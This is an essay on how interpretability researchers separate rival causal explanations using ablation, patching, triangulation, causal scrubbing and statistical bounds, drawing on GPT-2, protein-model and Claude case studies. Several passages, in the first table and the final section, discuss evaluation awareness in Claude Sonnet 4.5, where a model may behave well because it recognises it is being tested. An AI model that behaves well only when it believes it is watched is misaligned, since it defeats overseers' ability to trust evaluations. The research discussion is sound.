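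## Which experiment rules out which rival explanation

In each of the seven cases, someone changed part of a system and could easily have drawn a conclusion from the result that was wrong or too strong. The table lists that conclusion, which the researchers did not always draw, beside its main rival.

| Case | Intervention | First reading | Rival explanation | What separated them | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
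| Games on a chip | Disable one transistor | It is a Donkey Kong transistor | It does a general job that only this game needs at start-up | Knowledge of the chip's design, not an experiment | What the 1,565 transistors with no effect do later in a game |
| MambaVision | Replace a block's output with its average | Block L2B4 matters most | Any change at that point does damage | An equally large shuffled change | Whether the sensitivity comes from the type of block or its position |
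| Name prediction in GPT-2 | Ablate the three name movers | They hardly matter | Other heads make up for the loss | Denoising, and measuring the other heads again after the ablation | How much of the compensation is a by-product of ablation |
| Facts in GPT models | Restore a layer's activations, then edit its weights | The layer stores the fact | Edits work at many layers, wherever the fact is | Editing each fact at several layers | Whether a model stores a fact in one place at all |
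| A direction in a GPT-2 MLP layer | Patch one learned direction | The layer carries the position of the repeated name | The patch opens a pathway that the model does not use | Patching the whole layer, and repeating the search with random weights | Whether two real signals cancel inside the layer |
| Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replace "Texas" features with "California" ones | The model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas | It links Dallas directly to Austin | The new answer, "Sacramento" | How much a direct route also contributes |
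| Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steer away from awareness | Awareness keeps the model from misbehaving | Steering damages the model, or makes it less cautious | Random features count against damage, but nothing yet separates awareness from caution | How much good behaviour depends on awareness |

### Why one remedy does not fit every case

In the name-prediction task, ablating the name movers, which normally produce the behaviour, reduced the logit difference by only 5%. A matched control would have led to an even greater underestimate of their role, because subtracting the damage from a random change would have left a smaller effect. MambaVision's attention blocks raise the same difficulty, since ablating all six together did far more damage than their separate effects would suggest.

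The opposite error is to credit a part with a behaviour when the behaviour fails for some other reason. The first block of the image classifier Swin-T seemed important until a random change of the same size did nearly as much damage. Removing several parts together doesn't help, because each removal adds its own damage. Testing an unrelated task can expose the error, but it didn't on the chip, where two other games kept running without a "Donkey Kong transistor" only because they happened not to need the same operation.

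Intervening on the learned direction in GPT-2, and perhaps making some fact edits, produced an effect that the altered component does not have when the model runs normally. A random direction is a poor control for this because DAS had searched for a direction with a large effect, which hardly any random direction could match. The comparison with the whole layer was more informative.

The conclusion about Dallas is the best supported, because the researchers had predicted a particular new answer. The awareness experiments could mislead in either direction. Misbehaviour may have risen because the model became less cautious rather than less aware, and where it did not rise, enough awareness may have remained to prevent it.

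Matched controls lower an estimate and joint ablations tend to raise it, so a researcher who uses only one of them can correct an error in only one direction.

### Agreement that counts, and agreement that does not

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as strengthening a causal inference by combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. The term comes from surveying, where it means calculating a distance that is hard to measure from others that are easier to measure.

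Suppose two tests each pass a false claim 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will pass a false claim only 4% of the time. But if the same fault causes both tests' errors, the rate stays at 20%, so the second test adds no evidence.

In an example from their own field, Lawlor and colleagues consider adjusting for differences between groups of people by stratification, propensity scores or other statistical methods. Applying all of these to the same data is not triangulation, because the same measurement errors and unrecorded differences between people affect every method. If the results agree, they are probably biased in the same way. Repeating a study or pooling similar ones does not solve this either, since both assume that the studies are unbiased.

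They propose five minimum criteria:

1. The researchers compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, with unrelated main sources of bias.
2. All the approaches address the same causal question.
3. The comparison allows for differences in when, and for how long, people were exposed to the cause.
4. The researchers state the main biases of each approach.
5. They also state the likely direction of each bias where they can, and ideally include approaches whose biases point in opposite directions.

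In a network, exposure roughly corresponds to where an intervention acts. Ablating a head at one token is a different exposure from ablating it at every token, and the name-prediction circuit's faithfulness score changed when researchers switched between the two.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should mainly plan triangulation, by choosing complementary approaches in advance. In most of the seven cases, however, the decisive experiment came later, often from a different group.

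### Patching and ablation can measure different things

Patching and ablation often fail the second criterion. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each part i adds an amount to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let cᵢ(x) be what part i adds on input x. Copying the part's contribution from input A into a run on input B changes the score by

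cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B),

while deleting the part on input B changes the score by

−cᵢ(B).

Patching measures how much a part's contribution differs between two inputs, while deletion measures how large that contribution is on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is zero. For example, if a part adds 10 to the score on both inputs, patching it leaves the score unchanged, but deleting it lowers the score by 10.

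Khemais also constructs a case of redundancy. In its smallest version, the score is the sum of two parts, and each part contributes 1 on input A and −½ on input B. The scores are therefore 2 and −1, so the answers differ.

| Run on input B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −½ − ½ = −1 | B's |
| One part patched from A | 1 − ½ = ½ | A's |
| One part deleted | 0 − ½ = −½ | B's |

Patching either part changes the answer, but deleting either part does not. A researcher who used only one of these methods would therefore call each part decisive or dispensable depending on the method.

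The theorem applies to ablation that sets the part's contribution to zero. Ablation by resampling from the matched input instead replaces cᵢ(A) with cᵢ(B), so in this additive network it has an effect of the same size as patching in the other direction. The disagreement comes from using zero as the replacement, not from a difference between removing and restoring.

Khemais notes that the example looks like self-repair although nothing in the network repairs itself. A gap between patching and ablation is therefore not enough to show that backup components exist. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because researchers measured the other heads before and after the ablation and found that some had changed, whereas the other parts of the idealised network never change.

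The parts of a real transformer interact, because later parts take in the output of earlier ones. Khemais compared the idealised predictions with 39 ablations of small trained transformers and found that the predictions were worse when this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 ablations, the theory seemed to work below a clear threshold of interaction, but the threshold disappeared in the other 25.

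### Which methods share an error

The table lists the main ways each method can mislead someone testing whether a part or circuit is the mechanism of a behaviour.

| Method | It can support a false claim if | It can miss a true one if |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | The part only enables the behaviour, or the patch does general damage | Another part makes up for the loss |
| Denoising | The part only passes on a result that earlier parts computed | The part needs others that are still corrupted |
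| Substitution | The new value promotes the new answer directly, or opens an unused pathway | A second route outweighs the change |
| Matched control | The random change is too weak | The random change does extra damage of its own |
| Keeping only the circuit | Another circuit could do the same | The ablation also removes something general that the circuit needs |
| Prediction on new inputs | A different mechanism leads to the same prediction | The new input also changes something else |

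Noising and denoising complement each other, as the OR and AND networks show. But if both use the same pair of inputs, neither can detect the effect of anything the inputs have in common. When the names were swapped in the GPT-2 task, the two methods agreed closely, partly because both inputs still repeated a name, so neither method revealed the heads that detect repetition.

Denoising and keeping only the circuit are less independent than they seem, because both test whether some parts of the network can produce the behaviour while the rest are disrupted. In the OR network, M and B each pass both tests alone, so passing both tests does not rule out a second pathway. To rule one out, a researcher has to remove the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives.

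The score for an isolated circuit can also serve two purposes, as *MIB* notes. The usual formula is

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated),

where each term is a logit difference. Some researchers want to find the parts that help with a task, and for them a score of 1.2 is better than 1. Others want to explain everything the model does, including what lowers its performance, and for them 1.2 is as far off as 0.8. Leaving out GPT-2's negative name movers might improve a circuit by the first standard and spoil it by the second. The benchmark therefore reports two separate measures.

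In substitution, as in denoising, a researcher inserts a value and checks whether an answer appears. Either experiment can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Predicting the exact new answer doesn't rule this out if the researcher searched for a direction that produces that answer. In the three-unit network, for example, patching along v gave exactly the predicted output of 5. The Dallas experiment is less vulnerable to this error, since nobody chose the "California" features for their effect on the answer.

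A matched control is less a separate method than a correction to noising, so the two together do not count as independent approaches.

Repeating a patch on new inputs, as *MIB* does with names and objects that do not occur in its public data, guards against a result that fits only the original examples, but it leaves all the patch's other errors in place. Predicting what the unaltered model will do on a new kind of input is a more independent test, as when both names were repeated in the GPT-2 sentences. An unnatural internal state cannot explain the model's errors there, because nobody changed its activations. Showing which heads are responsible still requires an internal intervention.

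### Several tests of one claim about proteins

*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) combines most of these methods in a study of ESM2-8M, a transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in a protein. Cells start nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, though they often remove it later. When the first position is hidden, the model nearly always predicts methionine. It did so even for most of 500 proteins whose recorded sequences start with a different amino acid.

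They claim that L6H8, an attention head in the last layer, takes a methionine signal from a marker at the start of the sequence. At later positions, competing predictions from other parts of the model outweigh this signal.

- Ablation: zeroing L6H8 at the hidden position stopped the methionine prediction in about 65% of sequences.
- Patching: they copied activations from runs with the first position hidden into runs with a later one hidden. Patching the start marker did nothing, while patching the last layer's attention output at the hidden position fully restored the prediction.
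- Keeping only the circuit: a small set of parts still predicted methionine at the first position every time. It also did so at 41% of later positions, where the full model never did.
- Changed inputs: they put a chain of identical amino acids (alanine) after the hidden first position. As the chain grew, the score for alanine rose while the score for methionine stayed about the same, and alanine won at nine or ten.

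The last two results both support the claim about competition, and each could have an alternative explanation that doesn't apply to the other. The isolated circuit might have predicted methionine too often because zeroing the rest of the model put the circuit in an unfamiliar state. The alanine experiment can't share that error because it changed only the input, but a longer chain changes more than the strength of one competing signal.

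Removing a signal and replacing it with a wrong one also gave different results. Removing position information at the hidden token, in any single layer, left the methionine prediction intact. Giving L6H8 the position signal of a later token weakened its attention to the start marker, which is evidence against the explanation that position is irrelevant. In the isolated circuit, removing the position signal made the model predict methionine everywhere, so the signal's role there is to prevent that prediction at later positions.

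The parts that compete with L6H8 remain unknown, so Jedryszek and Crook have tested one side of the competition much more thoroughly than the other.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

The protein study tested its claim piece by piece, whereas Redwood Research's 2022 *Causal Scrubbing* proposes a way to test a complete hypothesis at once. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) describes such a hypothesis as an account of what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

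Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what each part of a model does by replacing activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable. If an attention head passes on only whether the repeated name came first or second, its output on one sentence should work equally well in any other sentence with the names in the same order. If a part is irrelevant, its output from any sentence should work. The researcher makes all these replacements together and checks whether the model still behaves as before. A loss of the behaviour is evidence that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, whereas in an ordinary ablation it is evidence that the ablated part matters.

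Suppose that in the two toy networks, inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common, and the hypothesis is that M produces the output and B is irrelevant. The researcher therefore replaces B's value with the value it has for a random input.

- In the OR network, max(M, B), the output is right whenever the input is 1. When the input is 0, B is 1 half the time and wrongly turns the output on.
- In the AND network, M·B, the output is right whenever the input is 0. When the input is 1, B is 0 half the time and wrongly turns the output off.

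The scrubbed network is wrong on a quarter of inputs in both the OR and AND cases, so the hypothesis fails. Denoising would have supported the hypothesis in the OR network, and noising would have supported it in the AND network.

A pass is harder to interpret. The hypothesis that M and B both carry the input passes in both networks, so the test does not distinguish them. A hypothesis that treats every detail of every activation as important always passes, because it allows no replacements. A hypothesis can also pass if it omits one part that helps and another that does equal harm, because the errors cancel. A pass is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows the researcher to replace more.

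### How precisely to measure an effect

Chance can also make a weak claim look strong, especially if researchers watch the results as they come in and stop when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a statistical procedure for this problem. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and gives each trial a score from 0 to 1. The procedure estimates the average score over all those inputs and interventions.

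For n trials fixed in advance, an interval that contains the true average at least 95% of the time extends

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

to either side of the measured one. With 2,000 trials this is about 0.03. If the researcher may check after every trial and stop at any point, the simplest valid interval widens to 0.07. A more efficient version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, narrowed it to about 0.005 in experiments on GPT-2's name-prediction task.

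The procedure also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for this selection. If they test K parts and report the best, they have to divide the permitted 5% error rate by K.

In the GPT-2 experiments, Asiaee restored sets of heads in corrupted runs. Restoring three name movers recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour on average, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. For the larger circuit, 357 trials were enough to establish that the true average was at least 95%.

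These estimates are precise, but they come from denoising, which cannot detect the heads that determine where the name movers attend. The three-head circuit would therefore look almost complete however many trials a researcher ran. The score also caps recovery at 100%, so it would hide an effect that the intervention exaggerates. Asiaee acknowledges that the procedure does not establish whether an explanation captures the true causal structure.

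The interventions a study specifies can matter more than the number of trials. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Asiaee compressed a layer from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the smaller network responded to internal changes as the original did. Their responses matched in 98.4% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

### Three levels of causal claim

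Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes about mechanisms arise because the kind of evidence doesn't match the kind of claim. They use Judea Pearl's three-level ranking: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
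| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal in the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked on this run | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Even evidence from the right level may not be enough, because several explanations can fit all the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, and that can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, only patching the neuron Q could distinguish the two accounts of the small XOR network.

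The third level is easier to reach for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. This directly answers the last question in the table. Joshi and colleagues respond that a counterfactual also requires deciding what to hold fixed, and they list the question of when patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open problem. Their concern is most convincing for claims about concepts. To find out whether Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved on a prompt if it had not recognised a test, a researcher would have to know which change to the activations removes only that recognition.

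They also ran a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models. They compared the level of each paper's method with the level its wording suggests, treating "correlates with" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as the highest level. In 53.5% of claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. For 12.4%, the difference was two levels, as when researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" something. The rate was the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

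The review has several limits, most of which Joshi and colleagues point out themselves:

- A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications. People oversaw the work, but the checks against the original papers covered only 43 of the claims.
- Seven language models, including the original one, then classified every claim separately, and they agreed only moderately (0.56 for the level of the claim, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).
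- The papers were not a formal sample of the field.
- A cautious phrase such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".
- Many researchers write "the circuit" to mean the one they found, without claiming that it is the only one. Treating the 12 claims that depended only on such conventions as accurate lowers the rate to 47.0%.

The figure therefore describes how a reader could interpret the words. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

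### Whether the mechanism has to be identified

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues took a pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as the main alternative to their own. On this view, researchers should pick measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to a final goal, such as making a model safe. They should judge a method by how well it does on those tasks rather than by internal measures, such as how well it reconstructs a model's activations.

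Internal measures have misled researchers before. For example, autoencoders trained on random networks got description scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained networks. A practical task can quickly show that a method is useless. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. More careful causal wording would not have revealed this. However, the study tested only one kind of prediction, and the same tools might help with another.

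Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task counts towards the final goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that stopped working when the data changed, and fact edits that reverted when someone rephrased the question. If researchers knew which explanations remained possible, they could tell in advance where such failures are likely.

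The best pragmatic reply is that researchers can discover these failures by testing on more varied tasks. Identifying a mechanism also depends on assumptions about the model and the data, which may be no easier to check than the final goal. Joshi and colleagues concede that it is an open practical question whether these assumptions hold in real use, and they have not yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance.

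Which side is right depends on whether anyone can test the final goal directly. A developer who edits a fact can test the edit on hundreds of paraphrases and related questions, and can choose the layer that works best without knowing where the model stores the fact. A developer working on test awareness cannot do this, because the goal is good behaviour when the model does not think it is being tested, and the model may recognise any task the developer builds as a test. A high score could therefore mean either that the model behaves well in general or that it behaves well because it recognised the test, and only evidence about the mechanism can distinguish the two.
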